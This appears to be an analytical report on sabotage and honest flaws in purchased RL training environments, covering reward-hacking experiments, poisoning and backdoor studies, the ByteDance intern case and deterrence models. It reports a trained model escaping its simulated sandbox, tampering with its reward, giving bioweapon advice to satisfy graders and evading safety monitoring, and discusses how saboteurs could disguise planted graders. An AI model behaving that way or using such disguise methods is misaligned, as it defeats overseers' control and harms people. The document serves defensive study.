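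Anthropic doesn't say how many of these environments it bought and how many its own staff wrote, so the 10% can't be used as a defect rate for vendors. Some of the flaws may have been introduced after the environments were written. If the buyer's own software misconfigures an environment, the review will flag it even if the vendor delivered it without faults. Before blaming the vendor, a buyer would have to run the signed original on a clean system to see whether the problem remained.

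Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer than necessary. It doesn't report how often this happened, but says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Such mistakes are understandable when flags arrive faster than people can read them, but they would help an attacker a great deal. If automated monitors flagged all 8 altered graders and reviewers had an independent one-in-five chance of wrongly dismissing each flag, at least one altered grader would remain after review about 83% of the time.

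After the July incidents involving Irregular's test environments, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments again, this time for several weeks, while it built a monitor to detect escape attempts. By the end of August, most RL training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review.

### Training a model on 80 exploitable environments

Anthropic suspects that its work on the environments prevented worse incidents, and that the flaws it missed contributed to the ones that happened. To test this, it trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments with known loopholes. Monitoring had caught models cheating in some of these environments during actual training runs, and quality reviewers had found that cheating was possible in the rest.

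Anthropic then tested the trained model in simulated scenarios, some of which drew on the Hugging Face attack and the UK AI Security Institute's incidents. Another language model generated the response to every command, so no real system was at risk. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. It would also tamper with its own reward function, give advice on building bioweapons if that satisfied a grader, and keep trying to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat.

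For comparison, Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of its publicly available models, and none behaved as badly. Anthropic concluded that a lot of reward hacking in training can make a model willing to carry out long sequences of potentially harmful actions to complete a task. The August announcement gives no rates and leaves the details to a separate research post, so its readers can't tell how large the difference was.

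As far as Anthropic reports, nobody planted these 80 flaws, yet they still caused serious harm. An attacker who wants a model to misbehave in some general way might need only to deliver sloppy tasks, which would be very hard to distinguish from a careless contractor's work. Causing one particular behaviour requires writing something more specific, which leaves more evidence.

The experiment is limited evidence. Anthropic picked these environments because models could exploit them, so the trained model was exposed to far more cheating than it would have been in an ordinary mix. The announcement doesn't mention a comparison model trained on 80 sound environments, which would have helped to separate the effect of the loopholes from that of extra training. Anthropic also says that cheating in training isn't the only cause of bad behaviour, and that environments designed to teach good behaviour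 can substantially reduce reward hacking.

The result may also depend on the training set-up. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in its production coding environments later misbehaved in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at the UK's AI Security Institute without a commercial developer's environments. They saw only some of the effect, as suggested by the title of their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

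### Experiments with deliberate poison

Researchers testing deliberate attacks usually plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase in the model's instructions. The culprit's flaw in the invented delivery has no trigger, so ordinary testing would be more likely to reveal it.

Three experiments come fairly close to the case of a tampered environment bought from a vendor. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tampered with the tools and web pages that one model used while producing examples for another model to copy. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, trained game-playing programs against a rigged opponent. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added poisoned tasks to the RL training of language models.

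| Experiment | Share poisoned | How often the backdoor worked | Distance from commercial RL training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, online shop | 5% (200 of 4,000 examples) | 100% | Small open model that learned by copying examples |
| Boisvert and colleagues, websites | 2.3% (1,242 of about 54,000 examples) | 92% | Small open model that learned by copying examples |
| Liu and colleagues | 3% of play | 31% to 91% | Real RL, but on Atari games, with small networks that don't use language |
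| Guo and colleagues | About 2% (200 tasks) | About 60% to 76% | RL on language models, but open ones with 3 to 14 billion parameters |

The online shop experiment shows how an environment can corrupt a model without anyone touching the training data. The attacker controlled only a tool whose replies contained an instruction to leak the customer's details. A strong model obeyed it while recording examples, and a weaker model learned from the recordings. Training raised the rate at which the weaker model obeyed the instruction from 17% to 100%. It also raised the model's success on ordinary tasks from 23% to 44%, so a developer who looked only at those results would have seen an improvement.

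Boisvert and colleagues then tested whether four safety models, built to recognise harmful material, could screen out the poisoned examples. One caught 69% of those from the websites, but the others caught 7% or less. On the shop examples, the most any model caught was 21%, and that model also wrongly flagged about half of the clean ones.

Later RL training didn't remove the backdoor either. The researchers trained a poisoned model on 200 clean tasks for three rounds with GRPO, an algorithm that compares attempts with their group's average. Its success on ordinary tasks rose by about 10 percentage points, but the backdoor worked as reliably as before. The grader checked only whether the model finished the task, and a model can finish a task while leaking data.

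These models learned mainly by copying, so the result applies most directly to developers that reuse successful attempts as worked examples.

*Fox in the Henhouse* reports an attack success rate of over 90%, but for only one of the 12 combinations of game, algorithm and network in its main comparison. The lowest rate was 31%. Liu and colleagues argue that a developer would struggle to notice the attack in the training statistics. That looks right for the case they plot, but in another test the program's average Pong score during training fell from 19.4 to 15.8. Scores at other poison rates were erratic, so a developer might have blamed chance. Further training against normal opponents weakened one backdoor only from 83% to 70%.

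Many customer-service environments include a close equivalent of the rigged Atari opponent, a simulated customer played by another language model. Boisvert and colleagues used one in their shop. A vendor that supplied the customer along with the task could use it to influence the model being trained.

Guo and colleagues' experiment most closely resembles buying environments from a vendor, because their models learned from automatically graded tasks in mathematics, science and coding. The researchers poisoned only the tasks, so a buyer that inspected every grader would have found nothing. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models gave harmful answers in about 60% to 76% of tests, compared with 11% to 26% for models trained on clean tasks. The poisoned models' ordinary performance barely changed.

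Guo and colleagues say that 200 poisoned tasks were enough whatever the size of the training set, though the sets in their main tests all had between 8,000 and 13,000 tasks. The invented culprit wrote only 16 tasks and altered 8. In a test by Boisvert and colleagues, in which the attacker edited the examples directly, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 produced a success rate of 1%, and 100 produced 97%. So 8 altered tasks might achieve very little, but the comparison is loose because a model sees a recorded example a few times and may attempt an RL task hundreds of times. The jump between 80 and 100 is also a reason not to trust a small trial run that looks clean.

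*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as "essentially robust" to poisoned preference data (people's judgements of which answer is better) because it uses rules instead. However, the paper assumes that a trusted party runs the whole training process, and a developer that buys environments gets its rules from outsiders. GRPO also gives each attempt a single score. *Hail to the Thief* (2025), which studies training runs that accept attempts from strangers' computers, explains that if an attempt passes, the algorithm reinforces everything in it, including parts the grader never checked.

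### How common honest flaws are

Public sets of coding tasks have a higher rate of flaws than the 10% Anthropic reported, although the methods differ. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write wrong fixes that would still pass a task's tests, then ran each one and compared its behaviour with that of the project's real fix. An older Claude model fooled the tests on 11 of 49 tasks, or 22%. A newer one fooled them on 58%, averaged over three runs. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) covers a wider range of command-line tasks. Three models looked for shortcuts in 1,860 tasks and found them in 409, also 22%.

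Models also come across such flaws without being asked to cheat. Rajan examined 873 attempts that had passed their tests and that other researchers had used to train a coding model. He classed 60 of them, about 7%, as wrong fixes. The true figure is uncertain because only language models judged the fixes, and a second model counted more wrong ones when it repeated the review.

One of the wrong fixes passed the tests even though it removed two security checks from the part of a program that issues login tokens. Nobody suggests that anyone planted this gap in the tests, but it would have looked very much like the culprit's work to a buyer who found it in the invented delivery.

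These are research collections, and a vendor's reviewers should remove some loopholes before delivery. Vendors don't publish their defect rates, so 10% is a reasonable starting point for the hypothetical delivery, though using it means treating each task as Anthropic treated a whole environment.

### Eight planted flaws among 47

If the review flags 10% of the 392 honest tasks (about 39) and all 8 altered ones, the buyer has about 47 flagged tasks, of which about one in six was altered deliberately. A stricter review lowers that proportion, because it finds more accidental flaws but can't find more than 8 planted ones.

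| Honest tasks that the review flags | Honest flags | Flags that point to a planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as at Anthropic | 39 | 1 in 6 |
| 22%, as with Rajan's older model | 88 | 1 in 12 |
| 58%, as with Rajan's newer model | 227 | 1 in 29 |

As models get better at finding loopholes, the share of deliberate flaws among those they find will probably shrink.

Even one in six is much too high for an ordinary delivery, because that figure applies only when a saboteur worked on the delivery. If saboteurs worked on only one delivery in 100, reviewing all 100 would flag about 4,000 honest flaws and 8 planted ones, so about 1 flag in 500 would point to a deliberate flaw. A buyer that treated every flaw as a possible attack would nearly always be accusing honest people.

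The buyer may not need to know which flaws are deliberate to get a refund. If the contract allows errors in 2% of the tasks, the 39 honest flaws alone exceed that limit, and the buyer can reject the delivery or claim for the faulty tasks without alleging sabotage. Intent matters if someone wants to dismiss or ban a contributor for sabotage, or go to the police, and one suspicious grader is weak evidence of intent.

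### Signs that a flaw was deliberate

The easiest sign to look for is a cluster of flaws from one author. The buyer can count flaws per author if the vendor recorded who wrote each task, for example through personal signatures. The culprit would have at least 8 flagged tasks out of 16, while the average honest contractor would have one or two. If each honestly written grader has a 10% chance of a flaw, an honest contractor would reach 8 only about one time in 16,000.

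But contractors are not equally careful. One who rushed or misunderstood the work might get 40% of his graders wrong, and would reach 8 flaws more than a quarter of the time. A cluster of flaws is therefore a good reason to review a contractor's work, but weak grounds for accusing him. An attacker could also easily avoid a cluster by spreading the 8 flaws over four accounts. Each account would then have three or four flagged tasks, and about one honest contractor in five would have at least three.

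The next step is to sort the flaws by what they teach. A careless contractor should make a variety of mistakes, such as a vague prompt, a broken test or an answer left in the project's history, but the culprit's 8 graders all reward weaker security. If one honest flaw in 20 also rewards weaker security, which is a guess, about two of the 39 honest flaws would be of that type. Deliberate flaws would then make up 8 of the 10 that reward weaker security, compared with one in six of all the flaws, again assuming that there is a saboteur.

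Several graders may also share a bad line for an innocent reason, either because their author copied a template or because the same language model wrote them all. An investigator can check whether other people who used the template have the same line, and can ask to see the author's conversations with the model. If the line is in the template, the next person to investigate is whoever wrote the template.

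Reviewers can also ask what the flaw is for. Most honest loopholes let a model do less work. In Rajan's examples, one fix skipped the exact case that the test checked, and another recognised the test and looked up the answers in a table. A grader that passes only fixes that disable an unrelated permission check makes the model do extra work that nobody asked for and that doesn't help fix the bug. That is difficult to explain as an oversight, because somebody had to write the line that requires it. It could still be innocent if, for example, the check kept blocking the tests on the contractor's own computer, so he switched it off and recorded the result as the correct one.

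A clever attacker would choose a flaw that looks like laziness. For example, they could leave out a test for a security check, so that the grader accepts fixes with or without it, and let the model find the shortcut by itself. Nobody could tell from reading the grader whether the omission was honest, but the disguise would weaken the effect on the model.

The edit history may then be the best evidence available. An investigator would want to know whether:

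- the flaw was in the first draft or arrived later, in a small edit of its own;
- the author once had a test for the missing check and deleted it;
- he changed the grader after a reviewer had solved the task;
- he gave a reason for the change, and whether the reason was true.

A deleted test is much stronger evidence of a planted flaw than a test that was never written. The vendor can find the deletion only if it keeps drafts, and many tools save only the version that the contractor submits. A contractor who expects an investigation can also write the flawed version first, so that the drafts show no deletion. Messages or payments from an outsider would be stronger evidence than anything in the files, but a buyer can't get those, and a vendor may not be able to either.

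Language models are better at finding a flaw than at judging why it is there. Rajan cites a test in which a model judge recognised malicious code changes with 55.4% accuracy, hardly better than guessing if half of the changes were malicious. A buyer could use models to group flaws by author and effect, and have people judge intent.

### Repairing flaws without losing the evidence

Anthropic asked the people responsible for each environment to repair it. That is sensible for honest mistakes, because the author knows the task best and can probably fix it fastest. In the invented delivery, the same request would show the culprit what the buyer had found and let him replace his 8 graders with subtler ones. Somebody else should repair a suspicious task, and the buyer should keep the original. The vendor should also search the author's other work before telling him that anyone has noticed.

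Repairs often go wrong. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the wrong fixes, and 62% of those tests also rejected the correct fix. A second model judged 7 tasks to be sound after the repairs, but running the tests showed that only one was. A buyer that re-certifies a task should therefore run the repaired grader on a correct solution and on the wrong one that exposed the flaw. Running both would catch a careless repair, and probably a dishonest one that left the same flaw in place.

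According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a public set of coding tasks, repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks in 404 engineer-hours, or about 50 minutes per task. At that pace, one engineer could repair or retire all 47 flagged tasks in a week. Working out whether anyone meant harm could easily take longer, but the buyer can remove the flaws from training without waiting for the answer.

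If the vendor has sold the same tasks to other developers, it has less freedom to wait, because they may be training on the altered graders while it quietly investigates the contractor. It can send them the hashes at once without naming a suspect.

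## The ByteDance intern accused of sabotaging model training

The best-known person accused of deliberately interfering with a developer's training runs is Tian Keyu, a former intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024 and later sued him.

The case involves no vendor or bought environment. ByteDance accused Tian of disrupting colleagues' training runs and wasting resources, not of teaching a model anything. According to 东方财富网's *被字节跳动开除的实习生创业做“世界模型” 项目完成近3000万美元投资* (2026), people in the industry called it "model poisoning", but nobody has reported that a model learned a planted behavior from it. The case matters to buyers of environments because ByteDance knew from the start who its intern was and could punish him directly, advantages that buyers usually lack.

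### What ByteDance says he did

Tian was a graduate student at Peking University and worked as an intern at ByteDance from 2021. According to the South China Morning Post, his team developed the company's advertising technology.

ByteDance made its accusation in an internal disciplinary notice on 5 November 2024, which 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) summarises. ByteDance identified the intern only by surname. It said that he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources, and that in June and July he wrote and altered code to attack the training runs of a team research project. ByteDance had already said in October that the interference didn't affect its commercial projects, its online business or its large language models.

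ByteDance doesn't appear to have explained how it identified him. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* mentions an internal investigation and says he exploited a vulnerability on Hugging Face to disrupt training for nearly two months. The duration fits the notice. But the article also says he broke into the company's language model, which is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's statement, so the article's account of the method may be wrong too.

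If the tampering lasted from June into July, ByteDance took weeks to stop someone whose attacks wasted computing power, which people running experiments tend to notice. An altered grader would probably be harder to notice, because the training run keeps working normally.

### What he says

In an October 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Tian admitted shutting down another intern's program, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026). He said he did this to free computing power for other researchers. He accepted that it was wrong but called it a "vigilante act", and said he had been treating someone the way that person treated others.

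东方财富网 describes a more selfish motive, without giving a source. It says Tian thought his own project was worth more and disrupted other people's training to get their processors. Both versions could be partly true, since he was presumably among those who could use any processors he freed.

Tian apparently denied everything at first. An unnamed ByteDance insider told 凤凰网 that he repeatedly blamed other interns while his university was handling the matter, and complained to the police that people were spreading false rumours about him. The insider said ByteDance sued because he showed no sign of accepting that he had done wrong. This account comes from one side of a lawsuit, but the denials matter because ByteDance knew the name of every intern on the team and still had to show which of them was responsible.

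Tian later admitted only to closing one program, whereas ByteDance accuses him of writing and altering code to attack the team's training runs over two months.

### Facts and rumours about the damage

Rumours about the incident spread through Chinese chat groups in October 2024, two months after the dismissal. According to *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars*, an anonymous audio recording that appeared on 18 October spread the story further. ByteDance responded the next day.

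| Claim | Who made it | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Tian interfered with another person's work | ByteDance | He admits shutting down one program |
| He attacked a project's training runs in June and July | ByteDance | No public evidence, and his own account is narrower |
| The attack affected more than 8,000 processors and cost over $10 million | Social media posts | ByteDance calls this "seriously exaggerated" |
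| It damaged ByteDance's large language models | Social media posts and some news reports | ByteDance denies it |
| The intern went to jail | Social media posts | No evidence |

Some news outlets repeated the rumours as fact. Fortune's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) gave the $10 million figure in its headline without qualification. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* described an attack on the systems that train ByteDance's large language model, a month after the company had denied that those systems had been attacked.

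ByteDance had an obvious reason to play down the damage in October, when it was responding to embarrassing rumours. When it sued in November, it had a reason to claim as much as it could justify, and it asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The true loss may have been larger than ByteDance could prove, but a loss of $10 million looks unlikely.

### Dismissal, lawsuit and ruling

ByteDance ended Tian's internship in August 2024 and reported him to Peking University. It also reported him to the Sunshine Integrity Alliance and the Enterprise Anti-Fraud Alliance, two Chinese industry bodies through which companies cooperate against misconduct.

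In November a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted ByteDance's lawsuit. Besides the damages, the company wanted a public apology and 20,000 yuan for expenses, according to TechNode (2024). NDTV noted that suing an intern for such a large sum is unusual in China.

The court eventually ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) and to forfeit all his wages. Bloomberg saw a copy of the ruling, and Chinese outlets relayed Bloomberg's report in October 2026. The outlets don't give the date of the ruling or say whether he had to apologise.

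The award is a sixteenth of what ByteDance asked for. 智东西's *前字节实习生创办世界模型公司，估值已达2亿美元* (2026) gives both sums and reports that the original claim was for losses from a wrongful act, while the court made its award for breach of contract. The ruling confirms that Tian broke his contract, but a court can find that without accepting everything his employer says about how he did it or what it cost. The press reports don't show whether the judges accepted the full account of two months of sabotage.

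The report to the university seems to have had little lasting effect. Peking University doesn't appear to have announced any penalty. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* says he is still a doctoral student there, while 智东西 says he received his doctorate in 2025.

### The prize

In early December 2024, about ten days after the court accepted the lawsuit, a paper with Tian as first author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. It presented a new way to generate images by predicting them piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元* notes that he wrote it with ByteDance's commercialisation technology team, whose project he was accused of attacking.

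Critics of the award thought a conference shouldn't honour somebody accused of wrecking colleagues' experiments, especially while the lawsuit was still open. The best reply is that the prize is for the paper, and nobody showed that its results were false. Taking it away would also have punished the co-authors, some of whom may have been harmed by the sabotage, and in December 2024 no court had ruled on the case.

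東方財富网's version of the motive strengthens the critics' case, because a researcher who takes other people's processors for his own project may owe his results partly to the extra computing power. But the objection is weak for this paper, which first appeared online in April 2024, two months before the tampering that ByteDance alleges.

The award stood, and it has probably been worth far more to Tian than the ruling cost him. In 2026 he founded a startup that builds world models, AI systems that simulate how the physical world behaves. It plans to use the ideas in the winning paper. 凤凰网 reports that the venture capital firms 五源资本 (5Y Capital) and IDG Capital confirmed their investment. The startup raised nearly $30 million at a valuation of $200 million, about 400 times what the court ordered Tian to pay, though the money belongs to the company and not to him. Its ten staff include other former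 ByteDance employees.

The industry bodies could warn employers about Tian, but he didn't need an employer. His investors presumably knew about the accusation, which had been in the news for two years, and decided his talent mattered more.

### An employer's hold and a buyer's hold

In the invented delivery, a vendor's contractor altered 8 graders. Even if the buyer were certain that he did it on purpose, it couldn't do most of what ByteDance did:

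| Step | ByteDance and its intern | A buyer and a vendor's contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who he is | Already knew | Has to ask the vendor, which may refuse or may not know |
| Stop him working | Ended the internship | Has to ask the vendor, and he can apply to another one |
| Take back his pay | Won forfeiture of his wages in court | Can withhold money from the vendor, but not from him |
| Sue him | Had an agreement with him and a local court | Usually has no contract with him, and he may live abroad |
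| Warn others | Told his university and two industry bodies | Has no name to give them |

A buyer could get some of this hold through its contract with the vendor. The contract could require the vendor to name suspected saboteurs and to make its contractors agree that the buyer may sue them directly. The buyer would still struggle to collect much, since the hypothetical contractor earned only about a seventh of what Tian had to pay.

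Tian worked under his real name at a company that controlled his pay and access, and he still shut down a colleague's program. He may have expected that nobody would trace the shutdown to him, which would explain why he blamed other interns. Or he may have believed he was in the right, in which case he probably didn't think much about the penalty.

Some vendors' contractors may be easier to deter than he was. A doctor who writes medical tasks in the evenings has a licence and a main career to protect, and can't easily raise $30 million after a scandal. Being named could be much worse for her than losing the contract. But the threat of being named works only if the vendor knows the contractor's real name, and a contractor can hide it with a rented account or a stolen identity. An attacker who plans ahead would be more likely to do that than an intern acting on a grudge.

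### What one case can't show

Another insider case from the same year ended in prison. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports on an engineer surnamed Wang at a technology company in Beijing. On 3 September 2024 he used his old login to enter a group of servers that his department had been told to stop using. He ran a command to delete everything in another department's directory and went home. The command ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it and destroyed 89 terabytes of data, including training material and the company's own models.

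Wang said he thought nobody needed the files. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to let an outsider use his employer's computers, and concluded that he was clearing space for that person's model. More than a month after the deletion, he wrote to the outsider that he would dare to do it again. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan. He lost his appeal.

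Investigators had these messages because the company had gone to the police. A buyer that suspects a vendor's contractor would have to persuade the police to investigate someone whose name it may not know and who may be in another country.

Wang's employer knew who he was too, and he also went ahead. Two such cases can't show whether insiders are less likely to commit sabotage when their employer knows who they are. If 1,000 insiders had a grudge and 999 did nothing because their employer knew who they were, the public would hear of one case. It would also hear of one case if only one insider had a grudge and his employer's knowledge made no difference to him. Telling these possibilities apart would take a count of people who considered sabotage and decided against it, and nobody has one.

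The public record also leaves out any insider who quietly changed what a model learned and was never caught. By contrast, ByteDance and Wang's employer both suffered damage that someone was bound to notice eventually. So the lack of public cases of planted graders could mean that few people try this or that few get caught.

The two cases also don't show whether harsher punishment works better. Wang deleted the files six weeks before the ByteDance story became public, so Tian's example couldn't have influenced him, and neither man could have known what a court would do. Their sentences might influence others now, since an insider reading about both in late 2026 would see that one man went to prison and the other has a startup worth $200 million.

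## Does naming the supplier deter?

A would-be saboteur has more to weigh than whether his name is on the record. Somebody must also find the damage, decide that it was deliberate and impose a penalty that hurts. If he weighs all this coolly, he will hold back when:

```
  chance that somebody finds the flaw
× chance that they judge it deliberate
× chance that they name the right person
× penalty
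> gain
```

Suppose the buyer in the invented delivery has a 50% chance of finding the 8 altered graders. If it finds them, it has a 20% chance of concluding that somebody planted them, and if it concludes that, a 90% chance of naming the right contractor. The chance of all three is 9%, so the penalty must be about eleven times the gain to deter him. If an outsider pays the contractor $20,000 for the job, the penalty must be more than $222,000, which is over twenty times what he earned from the delivery. At a 9% chance, the roughly $75,000 that a court ordered the ByteDance intern to pay would be an expected penalty of only $6,750.

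All three percentages are guesses. The 20% is low because honest flaws outnumber planted ones and often look the same, and the 90% assumes personal signatures and verified identities. Changing one factor at a time gives an idea of what each tool is worth:

| Change to the invented delivery | Factor that changes | Overall chance | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9% | 11 times the gain |
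| Only the company signs, and nobody checks identities | Naming the right person falls to 30% | 3% | 33 times |
| Signatures and identity checks never fail | Naming the right person rises to 100% | 10% | 10 times |
| Reviewers solve more tasks blind | Finding the flaw rises to 80% | 14% | 7 times |
| The vendor keeps every draft | Judging it deliberate rises to 40% | 18% | 6 times |

Signing and identity checks therefore help a great deal at a vendor that has neither. Once the vendor knows who wrote each grader, improving these checks further adds almost nothing, and any additional spending should go to blind solves and draft histories. A warranty raises the penalty mainly for the vendor, because a contractor with few assets can't pay much whatever the contract says.

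Blind solves have a further advantage if they are done before training. Whoever is paying the contractor presumably wants a model with a particular habit. If a reviewer removes the graders first, the model doesn't learn the habit, and the contractor may not get paid.

### Being caught matters more than the sentence

Research on crime suggests that the formula is wrong to treat doubling the penalty as equivalent to doubling the chance of being caught. The criminologist Nagin reviews the evidence in *Deterrence* and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people much more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

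A penalty has to hurt to deter people, but it doesn't have to be enormous. Richmond, Virginia, threatened much longer federal sentences for felons who used guns, with no apparent effect. In Florida, offenders who turn 18 move to the adult courts and face far harsher punishment, but their offending hardly changes. Under California's "three strikes" law, people who risked 25 years or more for their next serious offence had about 20% fewer arrests than similar people who didn't, though Nagin thinks the prison costs probably far outweighed the benefit. A randomised trial on unpaid fines found that the imminent threat of a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.

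Nagin also distinguishes between police catching offenders after a crime and acting as "sentinels" whose presence prevents one. He thinks most of the deterrence comes from the sentinel role, and that better investigations probably don't raise the risk of arrest much. In these terms, a signature helps investigators after the fact, while a reviewer who solves every task before delivery acts as a sentinel.

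This evidence comes mostly from street crime, so it applies only loosely here. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply but fraud was less affected, and altering a grader is more like fraud. Nagin also suggests that people can lose friends, work and social standing because of an arrest, even if the sentence is light. That would matter most to contributors with a profession to protect.

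A review from the research company NSI (2024) also ranks the likelihood of punishment first as a deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, because it is hard to measure and some people would rather get a punishment over with.

### Saboteurs inside organisations

Studies of workplaces are closer to the vendor's situation, but they measure different things and don't agree. *Do it OR ELSE!* examined an organisation with a strong security programme and found that employees were more willing to follow security rules if they expected severe penalties. Whether they thought a penalty was certain made no significant difference. This is the reverse of Nagin's conclusion, perhaps because everybody there already assumed that the company would catch violations. The study also measured employees' intentions to follow ordinary rules, which may have little to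 do with sabotage.

The best-known American source on actual sabotage is the *Insider Threat Study* by the U.S. Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to ESJ's *Best Practices Defending Against Insider Attacks* (2005), the study examined 49 attacks between 1996 and 2002. Most of the attackers were former employees motivated at least partly by revenge, usually after something had happened at work, and 62% of the attacks were planned in advance.

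Almost all of these insiders faced criminal charges, so their employers must have identified them. But the study included only people who had gone ahead, so it can't show how many others decided not to. Being identified didn't always lead to punishment. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT report that in one case involving deleted files, the employee resigned under an agreement with city officials and faced no charges.

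The large share of former employees weakens the case for relying on the fear of losing work to keep contractors honest, because someone who has already lost the work has much less to fear. Environment vendors hire people for short projects and sometimes cut their pay or time halfway through, so they probably create a steady supply of former contractors with a grievance. A vendor can at least close contractors' accounts on their last day and recheck the work they submitted in their final weeks.

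CERT later studied insiders who did their damage by programming, as a grader's author would. Some organisations had tools that logged every change to critical software, but either the tools allowed releases without a second person's approval or nobody checked the logs for unauthorised changes. An environment vendor could easily end up the same way, with valid signatures on graders that nobody has reviewed.

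### When better evidence backfires

Governments face a similar problem with cyberattacks, because they often can't be sure who is responsible. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this as a game between several possible attackers and one defender. The defender sees an ambiguous sign, such as an attack that seems to come from one country's servers, and decides whom to punish. She gains if she punishes a guilty party and loses if she punishes an innocent one. She can miss an attack, detect one that never happened, or blame the wrong party.

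An attacker in this model asks how much attacking would raise his chance of punishment, since she may punish him even if he does nothing. He holds back when:

```
gain < (chance of punishment if he attacks
        − chance of punishment if he doesn't) × penalty
```

In the invented delivery, if an honest contractor had a 2% risk of being blamed for a planted flaw, the culprit's 9% risk would deter only as much as a 7% risk, and the penalty would have to be 14 times the gain instead of 11. Careless accusations therefore weaken deterrence as well as being unfair.

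Baliga and colleagues prove that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. In an environment delivery, the equivalent of a false alarm is an honest mistake that looks planted. If the vendor cut its honest flaws from 10% of tasks to 2%, a review would flag about 8 tasks with honest flaws alongside the 8 altered ones, so half of the flagged tasks would be altered instead of one in six. Ordinary quality control may deter saboteurs better than a stricter signature would, because a bad grader stands out more when few graders are bad.

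Other improvements can lead to more attacks. In one of their examples, the United States sees a suspicious sign after three quarters of North Korea's attacks, and also a quarter of the time when there is no attack. The attacker's gain is a third of the penalty, and the United States strikes back only if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked. North Korea then attacks a quarter of the time. Suppose American analysts learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and find it in a quarter of the attacks. North Korea now attacks a third of the time. When the code is missing, the United States is less sure than before that North Korea was responsible, so it retaliates less.

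The same could happen to a vendor that starts keeping drafts. Sometimes the drafts will prove that a contractor deleted a test on purpose. The buyer may then be too quick to excuse a suspicious grader whose drafts look clean, which would help a contractor who planned ahead and wrote the flawed version first.

The model also implies that a false record of who did the work can be worse than no record. If five contractors borrow each other's logins, one of them can plant a flaw under a colleague's name. Even the group's genuine signatures then become less convincing, so all five can more easily deny their own work.

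Baliga and colleagues' main remedy is for the defender to commit to a response in advance. In their model, this makes every attacker attack less, although the best rule may be to punish less when the signs are very ambiguous. A contract is a good place for such a commitment. The vendor could agree, for example, to set aside all of a contributor's tasks whenever a certain number fail review, whatever the drafts contain.

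Their defender is careful because she is harmed when she punishes an innocent party. A buyer has less reason to be careful, because if it asks a vendor to drop the wrong contractor, almost all the harm falls on the contractor. The model also assumes that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is, and contractors usually won't. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, let the defender send signals about her ability to retaliate, and find that even unreliable signals can sometimes deter. A buyer might similarly tell contributors that it checks graders for sabotage without explaining how.

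### Four kinds of actor

Even a certain accusation deters only somebody it can hurt. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, build a game around this point. Their attacker is either vulnerable to blame or not. If he is vulnerable, and expects the victim to blame him, he holds back as long as the blame would cost him more than he gains. If he isn't vulnerable, he attacks whatever the victim knows. They conclude that a victim is rarely better off for improving its attribution, and that it should try to reduce the attacker's gain or raise the cost of blame. They wrote about states, but the distinction fits the people who might damage an environment:

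| Actor | Closest case | Name on the record | What a penalty can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless vendor | Irregular's misconfigured test environments | Its own | Payments and future orders |
| Aggrieved contractor | The ByteDance intern | His own, unless he rents an account | His pay and career, and his savings if a court can reach them |
| State-backed worker with a false identity | The remote workers hired under false identities | A victim's or an accomplice's | The account, until he gets another |
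| Intruder using a vendor's name | The 2026 TanStack attack | The vendor's or a contractor's | Nothing, unless investigators identify him |

The careless vendor is the easiest to deter. The buyer already knows from the invoice whom it paid, so signatures add little. It also doesn't have to prove intent, so the chance of a penalty depends only on the chance of finding the flaw. If that chance is 50%, the penalty must be more than twice the vendor's gain. Skipping the blind solves on the invented delivery saves the vendor $18,000, so a penalty of more than $36,000 would be enough, and the buyer could take that out of the $80,000 it held back.

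An aggrieved contractor may not want money, so it is hard to say what penalty would outweigh his gain. Naming him probably deters him if he still has a career to protect and believes someone will check. It deters him less after the vendor has dismissed him.

A state-backed worker who wants a salary has his own reason not to tamper with the graders. If his account earns $10,700 a quarter and tampering carries a 9% risk of losing a year's income, the expected cost is about $3,900. That might make him refuse a small bribe, but it won't deter him if his government orders the tampering, since the government can buy him another account. If the chance of discovering his real identity were 1%, the overall chance of punishing him in person would be about one in a thousand.

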